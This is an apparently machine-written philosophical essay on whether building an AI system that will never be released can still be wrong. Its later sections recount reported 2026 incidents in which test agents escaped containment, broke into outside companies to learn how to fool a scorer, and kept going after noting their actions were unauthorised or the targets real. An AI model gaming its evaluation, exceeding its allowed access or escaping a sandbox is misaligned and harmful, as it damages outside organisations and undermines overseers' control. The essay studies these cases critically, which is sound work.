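# Is it wrong to design a dangerous AI system that will never be deployed?

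## The argument and the words it depends on

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence sometimes design a harmful system on paper, or train one, so that they can measure it, warn about it or test a defence against it. Companies also build models that they then decide not to release. When outsiders object, a common reply is the no-deployment argument, the claim that designing a dangerous system is unobjectionable because nobody will ever use it.

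Deng and Liu's *The Relic Condition* (2026) shows how the reply comes up in practice. Deng and Liu set out to imitate two prominent scholars of cultural heritage from their published work alone. They used about 1,742 pages by one scholar and 35 papers, chapters and longer works by the other to work out how each typically defines a problem, weighs evidence and ranks objections. They then turned the results into instructions for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model. The resulting "scholar-bots" could review a manuscript, comment on a doctoral proposal, write a lecture and argue on a panel. Senior academics judged the output, and none of their six overall assessments put either bot below the Australian rank of Senior Lecturer.

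Deng and Liu find this alarming because a university could use such a bot in place of the scholar. They didn't ask either scholar for permission, because they were asking whether published work already exposes its author to this treatment. Instead, they commit to withholding the scholars' names and the prompts and files that make the bots work, and to destroying a bot's files if the scholar asks. They also promise that no bot "has been or will be publicly deployed".

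The harm at issue is to people's livelihoods, so this is a mild case. Deng and Liu also don't rely on the last promise alone. They admit to "a deliberate ethical tension" and compare their approach to how security researchers disclose software flaws. Still, the promise must add something to their defense, since otherwise they would have no reason to make it.

### The argument in standard form

Stripped of everything else that a builder might say in their own defence, the reasoning runs as follows.

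1. Only harm from a system's use can make its design objectionable.
2. This system will never be used.
3. So its design is not objectionable.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If only harm from use can make the design objectionable (premise 1), and the system will never be used (premise 2), then the design is not objectionable. A critic therefore has to deny premise 1 or premise 2. Describing how terrible the system would be in the wrong hands does not help, because a defender of the argument can grant all of that.

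Premise 1 is an ethical claim, and people do seem to hold something like it. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) describes asking students in his Cambridge course what accountability someone has if they design or code an algorithm but take no part in its use. The students usually answer at first that only the users could be accountable. Chiodo replies with the example of the psychologists James Mitchell and John Jessen, who designed interrogation techniques for the CIA, including waterboarding. The American Civil Liberties Union sued them on behalf of three former prisoners, one of whom had died in custody, and the parties settled in 2017. Chiodo also cites the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on the "providers" who develop AI systems as well as on the "deployers" who use them.

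These are good replies to the students, but they don't refute premise 1. The CIA did use the techniques, and the Act's definition of a provider, as Chiodo quotes it, concerns a developer who places a system on the market or puts it into service. A designer can share the blame for harm that others do with a design, even if there would have been nothing to blame anyone for had nobody used it.

Premise 2 is a prediction, and a strong one. "Not now" and "probably not" are both weaker than "never".

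### From a document to a product

Whether the prediction is true depends on how far the system's development has got, which takes a few terms to describe. Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In training, the model receives examples and produces outputs, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its internal units. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. An AI agent can act in the world with limited human oversight, for instance by operating a computer,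 whereas a plain chatbot only returns text.

A system can reach any of five stages.

| Stage | What exists | Has it run? | Has the builder released it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written design | A specification or an algorithm | No | No |
| Trained and stored | Weights in a file that nobody is running | Only during training | No |
| Run in tests | A working system with test tasks | Yes | No |
| Used internally for work | A working system with real tasks | Yes | No |
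| Deployed | A system that outsiders can use | Yes | Yes |

The step from the top row to the one below it is the step from design to building. Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, makes the same distinction between an algorithm, which is a procedure, and the program that carries it out on a computer, and observes that ethical discussions of machine learning mostly concern the program. Most uses of the no-deployment argument also concern the program. The argument is worded as a claim about design, but the people who make it have often built something.

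Real projects don't fit the table neatly. A model produces outputs throughout its training, and developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing, so hardly any models have been trained but never run. The scholar-bots don't fit neatly for a different reason. Deng and Liu trained nothing and left the weights of GPT-5.4 unchanged; they contributed only text. Anyone with that text and access to a comparable model would have something close to a working bot, which is presumably why they describe their method only in outline and have not released the files.

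### What "used" can mean

The scholar-bots have been used, in the ordinary sense of the word. In their abstract, Deng and Liu write that the bots were "deployed" across supervision, peer review, lecturing and debate. In their ethics section, they promise that no bot will be "publicly deployed". The two statements are consistent only because the second includes the word "publicly". Ten research students, all personally known to one of the researchers, also tried the bots on academic questions of their own choosing. Nine used them to compare theories and five to polish their writing.

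Technical definitions do not settle what "deployment" means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for both internal use, for the developer's own purposes, and external use. Under the AI Act, a deployer is roughly anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, which could well include the company that built it. Here, "deployment" has a narrower meaning, which is making a system available to people outside the organisation that built it. This is what people usually seem to mean when they promise not to deploy a system.

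In the wide sense of "use", every run of the system counts as use. Premise 1 is then plausible, because it is hard to see what damage a system could have done if it has never run anywhere. But premise 2 is false of any system that has been tested even once.

In the narrow sense, only release counts as deployment. A careful builder might then be able to assert premise 2 about a system that has run in the laboratory for months. But premise 1 becomes the claim that only harm *after release* can make a design objectionable. That is hard to defend, since nobody would excuse an explosion at a chemical plant because the firm had not yet sold any of the chemical.

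So each premise is plausible in one sense of the word, but in that sense the other premise is usually false. Accepting premise 1 in the wide sense and premise 2 in the narrow one is equivocation, and the conclusion does not follow. The argument has to use one sense throughout, and premise 1 is plausible only in the wide sense. The argument then covers only systems that never run at all, a much smaller class than its defenders usually have in mind.

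### Two kinds of danger

A defender could also suggest that "used" should mean "put to its harmful purpose". A locksmith who tests a new pick on her own front door has used the pick, but she has not burgled anyone. Deng and Liu could similarly say that ten students have tried the bots, but no university has replaced a scholar with one.

How good this reply is depends on where the danger comes from. A system can be dangerous because of what it enables people to do, such as plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or because it acts in ways that its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes much the same distinction between risks from malicious use and risks from malfunctions, and it puts loss of control in the second group. One system can be dangerous in both ways. An agent that finds weaknesses in software can help a criminal,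 and it may also break into a system that nobody told it to touch.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts systems differently, by how they became dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment. The cause may be deliberate action, a mistake, the system's surroundings or changes it made to itself. A model that someone corrupted on purpose may do harm either as a tool or by acting on its own, and that difference is the one that matters for the no-deployment argument.

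The locksmith's reply has some force when the danger lies in what people could do with the system. No harm occurs until someone with a harmful aim gets hold of it, and a builder who admits only trusted colleagues has done a good deal to prevent that. The scholar-bots are an example, since a bot takes nobody's job until an employer installs it. The reply fails when the danger lies in what the system does itself, because such a system can cause harm once it is running and connected to things it can damage, even if its builder is running it for a peaceful purpose.

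### The argument at each stage

If the system is deployed, premise 2 is false and the argument fails. But a builder can truthfully call a system unreleased even if it is in use all day inside the organisation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI internally, including in safety evaluations. A system used this way has real tasks and access, so its mistakes have consequences, and any of the staff who run it could misuse it. The builder may have excellent precautions against these risks, but that defence depends on the quality of the precautions and is different from claiming that nobody will use the system.

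A dangerous system is easier to defend when it is built for testing, because a tester can seal it off in a way that someone who wants useful work from it often cannot. Containment, the technical and organisational measures that keep a system and its effects inside the laboratory, then protects the public even if the system misbehaves. The builder's defence depends on the premise that "this system will never affect anything outside the test". This is an engineering claim that can be checked, but it is not safe to assume. The Singapore Consensus describes AI behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and tests have already done harm outside the laboratory.

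The argument is strongest for a model that sits in storage, because a file of weights does nothing, whichever kind of danger the model poses when it runs. The weak point is that "this system will never be used" leaves open who might use it. A builder can promise never to run the system, and may keep the promise, but premise 2 requires that nobody else runs it either. Yampolskiy imagines an unsafe AI that sits in a laboratory "with no intention of ever being deployed" until hackers or campaigners for machine rights release it. He classifies this case under dangers that arise after deployment, so the builder's intention no longer affects the classification once the system is out.

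Storing a system unused also doesn't settle questions about what went into its training. Chiodo recounts how a developer collected 40,000 photographs from the dating service Tinder to train a classifier to tell men from women. A woman whose pictures were among them told a journalist that she did not like the idea of people using them for this sort of research. Her complaint does not depend on whether anyone ever ran the finished classifier. If it is fair, premise 1 is false even in the wide sense.

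The defender's case is strongest when the design exists only in writing, because there is nothing to run. For the largest models, turning the document into a working system would also take a great deal more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Unethical Research* (2016), which discusses how someone might create a malevolent AI on purpose, is an example of work at this written stage. Its stated aim was to help computer scientists and security experts prevent that. But when a bot consists of instructions to an existing model, the document is most of the system, and a reader who has it can do the rest in an afternoon.

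## The case that an unused system raises no objection

The no-deployment argument is strongest for a design that exists only on paper, so this section presents its defenders' case for such a design. They most need a reason to accept premise 1, that only harm from a system's use can make its design objectionable. They can look for one in the ethics of harm, in freedom of inquiry, in a view about which decisions deserve blame, and in the way new technologies spread.

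### Nobody to complain

Many people think an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. On this view, a critic of a design has to name someone who is worse off because of it. Suppose a researcher writes a detailed plan for an AI system that would attack power grids, shows it to nobody and burns it a week later. Nobody loses electricity, and nobody was ever likely to. It is hard to say who could complain, or about what. This view owes a lot to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, although Mill was asking when society may interfere with someone, and an act can be wrong without justifying interference.

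The view is plausible only if it counts risk as well as harm. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong, because he put other people in danger. But the view can't count every risk, however small, or driving sober would be wrong too.

This repair partly helps the defender, who now has to show only that the system is very unlikely to be used, not that it certainly never will be. But how unlikely use has to be depends on how bad the result would be. Most people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a neighbour's window, but not of killing everyone on the street. So a defender who relies on the risk being small weakens their case by granting that the system would be terrible in the wrong hands.

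### A design as a piece of knowledge

Defenders can also argue that a specification is knowledge of how something would work, which is different from doing it. Mathematicians prove theorems that turn out to have military uses. Crime novelists work out how to poison someone and get away with it, and people don't treat them as criminals for it.

Past attempts to suppress dangerous knowledge support this view. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes some of them. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.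 The US government also imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters wore the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the export controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan are arguing about what governments should restrict, and an act can be wrong even if governments shouldn't restrict it. Still, if it is usually a mistake to stop people from *publishing* how ciphers work, it seems odd to object to someone who works out a dangerous design and keeps it to herself.

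But this defence is weaker if she keeps the design to herself. Encryption was worth protecting because so many people could use it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar case, programs that automatically search software for weaknesses. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but they became a core part of protecting software, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. A design she never shares gives the public no such benefit, so her freedom to work on it lacks much of what makes a researcher's freedom valuable to other people.

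The comparison with a proof or a novel also gets weaker as a design turns into a working system. The code on the T-shirts described an algorithm, but a computer could also run it once somebody typed it in. Weights are even less like a proof, because hardly anyone can learn anything by reading billions of numbers, and the main reason to have them is to run the model. Freedom of inquiry is therefore a better defense of designing a system than of building one.

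### Who decided to release it?

Critics of dangerous designs may be blaming the wrong decision. Someone has to decide to release a finished model to the public, and if things then go badly, the decision to release it is the one to judge. On this view, a builder who decides against release has made the important decision correctly. The law sometimes draws a similar line, as in the European Union's AI Act, which has an exemption for scientific research.

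A passage by Connor Leahy and Stella Biderman in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) appears to support this view. They wrote the guest contribution as leaders of EleutherAI, a research collective that trains and publishes language models. They write that someone behind every deployed model said "this model is good enough to deploy", and they think we can and should judge this decision on moral grounds. In their view, critics who leave it out draw attention away from the people with the power to release a model or hold it back. They accuse OpenAI of wanting the public to believe that its language model GPT-3 was too dangerous for general use but safe enough for Microsoft to sell to companies.

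However, Leahy and Biderman don't say that the decision to deploy is the only one to judge, and they are discussing models that companies do deploy. They also think a model is broken at its core if mere exposure to unethical text makes it dangerous, and they call putting such a model behind filters and human moderators a temporary patch. To control dangerous technologies, they write, "we need to hold their creators accountable".

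Objections can reach even further back than a system's creators. Google had not released models as large as those EleutherAI was building, but it supplied the computing power to build them. Leahy and Biderman quote Jack Clark's newsletter on this oddity: "Factories are opinions". If it is fair to ask why Google lent out its computers, it is surely fair to ask why EleutherAI trained models on them.

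The defence that release is a separate decision is most convincing when different people build and release the system. If a colleague takes a model that its builder meant to keep locked up and publishes it knowing the dangers, much of the blame moves to the colleague. But the builder escapes blame entirely only if they had no reason to expect this. A pharmacist who sells poison to a man who has just said he wants to kill his wife can't excuse the sale by saying that the man made his own decision. The philosopher John Forge has raised a related objection against people who design weapons. And in a company that both builds and releases models, the same managers may make both decisions, in which case treating release as a separate decision doesn't shift the blame to anyone else.

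### Invention and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI's effects depend on its use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four things that people often group together as "AI progress". *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology, and *diffusion* is the broader social process through which adoption increases.

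An invention can take a long time to have an effect. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because their owners had to redesign the buildings around production lines and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades too, however quickly the methods improve.

A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic fits the no-deployment argument especially well. The tool seemed highly accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs turned out to be whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so during validation the tool was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made. The fault was there from the beginning, but it could not harm patients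 until a hospital relied on the tool, so no patient would have had grounds for complaint if Epic had never released it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept the no-deployment argument for a case like this one. They write that both benefits and risks arise "primarily" from deployment, and their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) omits that qualification: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." But the conclusion they draw is that people should worry less about the speed of development and work more on what happens at deployment. Someone could follow this advice and still think that a laboratory did wrong when it built a particular model.

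Kapoor and Narayanan also do not apply the point about slow diffusion to every danger. In the essay on government intervention, they say that slow diffusion is their argument about jobs. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability and on how well society prepares. They note that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They also would not expect one builder's restraint to keep a capability out of circulation for long, since they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

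The point about diffusion is also weaker for systems that are dangerous because of what they do on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can keep control of advanced AI without first making sure that it has the right aims. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes this and five of their other theses. If it is right, a system might do serious damage before any customer has adopted it. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems reach recursive self-improvement, in which they make themselves more capable.

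### AIXI, a design that nobody can run

Almost none of these worries arise for one famous design, AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The agent starts in an unknown environment. After each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it aims to collect as much reward as possible. To choose an action, it considers, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program could describe. It works out what would happen in each one for every possible series of actions and averages the results, giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will keep choosing this way.

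*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) gives the rule as a single formula, which is easier to read in two parts. The first part adds up the weighted predictions of all the environments:

$$\xi(x_1 \dots x_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n) = \sum_{\rho} 2^{-K(\rho)} \, \rho(x_1 \dots x_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n)$$

The second part uses this total, $\xi$, to pick the agent's first action:

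$$\arg\max_{a_1} \sum_{x_1} \max_{a_2} \sum_{x_2} \dots \max_{a_n} \sum_{x_n} (r_1 + \dots + r_n) \, \xi(x_1 \dots x_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n)$$

Here $a_1$ is the first action, $x_1$ is the observation and reward that follow it, $r_1$ is the reward alone, and $n$ is how many steps ahead the agent looks. The agent chooses later actions by the same rule, holding fixed what has already happened. Each $\rho$ is a candidate environment, which gives a probability for any series of observations and rewards given the agent's actions. $K(\rho)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. The alternating maxima and sums mean the agent picks the best action at each step and averages over what might happen next.

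A machine that followed this rule could be extremely dangerous. The agent tries to increase only its reward, so it would harm people whenever it expected more reward from doing so. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter says there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can earn more reward in one environment without earning less in another. But AIXI would start out ignorant, so an agent that already knows a good deal about Earth can do better here, and AIXI would be a poor choice for driving a car.

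But nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K(\rho)$ for every environment. Hutter calls AIXI's incomputability its major drawback. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he described it as closer to a theory or a definition than to an algorithm, because it was "only limit-computable". This means that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody could be sure that it had settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, later showed that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit-computable. They did find a limit-computable version that comes within a small margin of the best expected reward, but there is still no general way to tell when its guesses have settled.

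For AIXI, premise 2 follows from a theorem. Neither a thief nor a less scrupulous successor could run the system, so Hutter didn't need to promise anything. The formula itself endangers nobody, and no one will ever have to decide whether to release the agent it defines. Anyone who still objects to writing it down must be worried about something other than AIXI itself.

People who object to an unused system could be worried about what others might make from it. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) presented what they call the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They say it had been unclear until then whether the theory could lead to practical algorithms. Their agent samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, rather than searching them all. It also replaces AIXI's average over all environments with an average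 over a much smaller family of models, which make predictions from recent history. The agent gave encouraging results in test environments that involved chance and hidden information. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the learning part so that people can build in background knowledge more easily.

This is a weak objection to the original formula. The approximations took new ideas and years of further work, and the people who built them could have asked then whether the result would be safe. Agents that learn in small test environments are also very different from the ideal agent in the equation. But the theorem that AIXI is incomputable doesn't cover designs that merely resemble it, so a builder can't use it to defend a design that would work. AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that designing a dangerous system is always wrong, but it is a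 much weaker defense for someone who has written the instructions for a scholar-bot.

### What the argument does not permit

Even if all these arguments succeed, they justify very little beyond designing the system and keeping it unused. Testing the system is a separate act, and it can be reckless even if designing the system wasn't wrong.

The argument also doesn't excuse careless storage. Someone who leaves the weights on a badly protected server can't still claim that use is very unlikely, since she has made it more likely. The same goes for a written design if it contains most of what a reader would need to build the system.

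Publishing a design is harder to reconcile with the argument than either of these, because a builder who posts it online can't promise that nobody who downloads it will deploy the system. She may still have a good case for publishing, as the people who released encryption software did, but she can't base it on the claim that the system will never be used.

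## Harm done before any release

A builder who never releases a dangerous system will usually still want to run it to find out what it can do. The no-deployment argument applies to her only if premise 1 is true in its narrow sense, that nothing a system does before release can count against building it. In 2026, however, AI systems being tested broke into the computers of several organisations not involved in the tests.

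### Three dangers that come before release

In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, criticised AI companies' safety policies for concentrating on tests just before release. METR argued that a powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it, even while only its developer has access to it. Testing just before release makes more sense for products such as toys, which mainly endanger customers and so pose little risk until they are sold.

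METR had three dangers in mind. Someone could steal the model, or the methods behind it, and use it to do harm. Employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents could pursue goals that nobody gave them. An agent working inside a company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade people to help it. METR added that agents could misbehave this way even during training.

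Researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results, and METR wants the same rule for developers of very powerful AI. The comparison is a good one, because a laboratory that stores smallpox needs security even though it has no plan to release the virus.

METR also objected to secrecy. A company that develops a dangerous model without telling anyone exposes the public to a risk they don't know about and haven't agreed to. Those people have a complaint even if nothing happens, so the secret development can be wrong even on the view that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. The plan that its author burned after a week is different because it left nobody with a complaint.

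None of this shows that building such a model is always wrong. Most of METR's recommendations were about how to build one: testing it earlier, protecting the weights, monitoring what happens inside the company and telling the public more. But METR also said that developers should avoid building models that their precautions can't handle, and a promise not to release the model doesn't meet that condition.

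In January 2025 METR mainly described what could happen. In 2026 it examined unreleased models at four leading companies and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents in internal use could plausibly start running without permission, but not hide this on a large scale from an active investigation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on its public models to find out what the models could do without them. It intended the agents to work separately and without access to the open internet.

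The agents got past both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) reported that they also used accounts on four other online services. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to cybersecurity tests.

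Two models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played the smaller role. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model of similar size played the larger one. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and only a few employees used it. OpenAI says the model was "never intended for public release", so it closely fits the kind of system the no-deployment argument covers.

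OpenAI also brought in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, who spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack.

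The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that may have had no solution. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but their messages show that they expected the automated scorer to check their method too. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. It was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method.

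This confirms METR's warning about agents, though in a modest form. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have stopped them if it had known. But they did it to complete their task, and there is no sign that they sought power for its own sake. Their motive probably didn't matter much to the people at Hugging Face who had to clean up afterwards.

OpenAI also found that in May, before the test, agents in training runs had used login credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and that anyone could find online. So a system can harm outsiders even during training, before it has done any work or taken a formal test.

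This account is fairly reliable, although much of it comes from OpenAI, the company at fault. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failure, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack separately. The outside investigators had less freedom, because OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they say these agents are often unreliable.

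### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reports that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model was doing an exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic ran these exercises with Irregular, an outside firm that provides such tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

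Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. At some point in each of the four runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further in. The third model, which Anthropic calls an internal research test model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

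Anthropic announced a fourth incident on 9 September. During a test in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took control of an outside organisation's machine and viewed one person's personal information, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Irregular had built that test too. Anthropic missed the incident in July because its first review left out a set of test sessions, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports.

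### Which cases fit the argument

The no-deployment argument does not apply to most of these models, because their builders meant to offer them to customers. The table separates these models from the others.

| Model | When and at what stage | Meant for customers? | What it affected | Who established it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | July 2026, test | No | Hugging Face and accounts on other services | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood |
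| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026, test | Yes | Hugging Face, in a smaller role | The same |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026, test | Yes | One organisation's machine | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July 2026, test | Yes | One company's database | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April to July 2026, test | Yes | 15 systems, including a security company's | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's internal research test model | April to July 2026, test | Apparently not | One company's application | Anthropic |

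OpenAI's internal model exactly fits the description of a system that will never be deployed. Anthropic's probably does too, although "internal" is a weaker description than "never intended for public release". The other four models still count against premise 1 in its narrow sense, because the builders' tests caused the harm, not customers' actions. But a defender can fairly point out that nobody had promised to keep those models unused.

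In the Hugging Face break-in, a system that its builder had no intention of releasing harmed people outside the laboratory. This one case is enough to show that a system can be objectionable because of harm it does before release.

It is less clear how often this happens. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote for its clients, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days don't amount to an industry pattern. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tests its models. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times and had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and the higher figure doesn't mean that there were 80 successful attacks.

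### The reply from containment

A defender might draw on Anthropic's first account of its incidents, in which the company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and set-up around a model. Much the same applies to the Hugging Face incident. The agents should never have been able to reach the internet, and if they hadn't reached it, nobody outside OpenAI would have suffered. On this view, the incidents are an argument against careless testing, but not against a builder who isolates her system properly.

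Much of this is true. Anthropic found trouble in only six of the 141,006 runs it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Nothing in these cases suggests isolation is impossible, and some kinds are very strong. For example, a model on a computer with no connection to anything else can't break into a company's database.

But with this reply, the builder abandons her original argument, which rested on her promise never to deploy the system. Keeping that promise was up to her. She now claims that the system is reliably contained, and she could easily be wrong about that without knowing it.

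OpenAI and Anthropic were both wrong about how isolated their tests were. OpenAI described its set-up as "a highly isolated environment" in the announcement where it admitted to the break-in. Anthropic told its models that they were offline because it thought they were. If asked beforehand, both companies would presumably have said, sincerely, that the tests were safe for outsiders.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also slow to discover these incidents. An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a run of ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened. By then Hugging Face had already announced that it had been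 attacked. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its first three incidents and about seven to discover the one from January. The organisations it managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything either. If Hugging Face had been less alert, Anthropic might never have looked. A builder who knows of no escapes therefore has only weak evidence that there haven't been any.

Even a very low failure rate can be too high if a company runs enough tests. At a rate of one in 23,500 tests, a company that runs 100,000 a year should expect about four break-ins. This estimate is rough, because four of Anthropic's six bad runs used the same scenario and so weren't independent.

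### Why each case needs its own evidence

A builder can't assume that a new model will stay contained just because the last one did. A locked freezer holds one virus about as well as another, but an AI agent can search for a way out, and a more capable agent may find one that earlier agents missed. What the agent learned in training matters too. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model, and that training had rewarded this behaviour. Anthropic also came to put more of the blame on its models. SC Media reports that by September the company was describing their reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. A builder therefore needs evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its containment.

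Tests of dangerous abilities make the problem worse, because testers often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. OpenAI says that the protections on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says that its own would have blocked what its models did. If they are right, then contrary to the no-deployment argument, the models were more dangerous to outsiders in the laboratory than in public products, at least in this respect.

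Testers sometimes choose not to isolate a model completely. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test. The institute reported in August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The testers may have had good reasons for allowing access, since a test without it can miss what a model would do online, but they couldn't have defended the test by saying that the model was isolated.

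Both companies have since tightened their precautions. CNA reports that Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests for several weeks and resumed them with a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and more monitoring. But according to California's complaint, on 20 September an agent running on another internal OpenAI model left its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. If this is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape but still couldn't reliably prevent one or promptly stop the run.

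A builder who relies on containment should therefore be able to say what precautions she took for the specific model and test. Anthropic's list of what could have prevented its incidents is a reasonable start. Someone should check every route to the internet before the test, watch the logs while it runs and read the transcripts carefully afterwards. These checks also have to cover contractors, since Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding between two firms.

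Having someone other than the builder do some of the checking would help. OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, and OpenAI disclosed this only after Reuters had made it public, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Outside reviewers have often had to work with what a company gave them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's risks using only Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic asked for only minor changes and redacted nothing, but a reviewer who has only the company's document can't confirm that a test environment is sealed.

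Outside reviewers are starting to get access that could let them check a claim of containment for themselves. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have. A builder who passed such a check would have a much better defence than a promise not to release the system.

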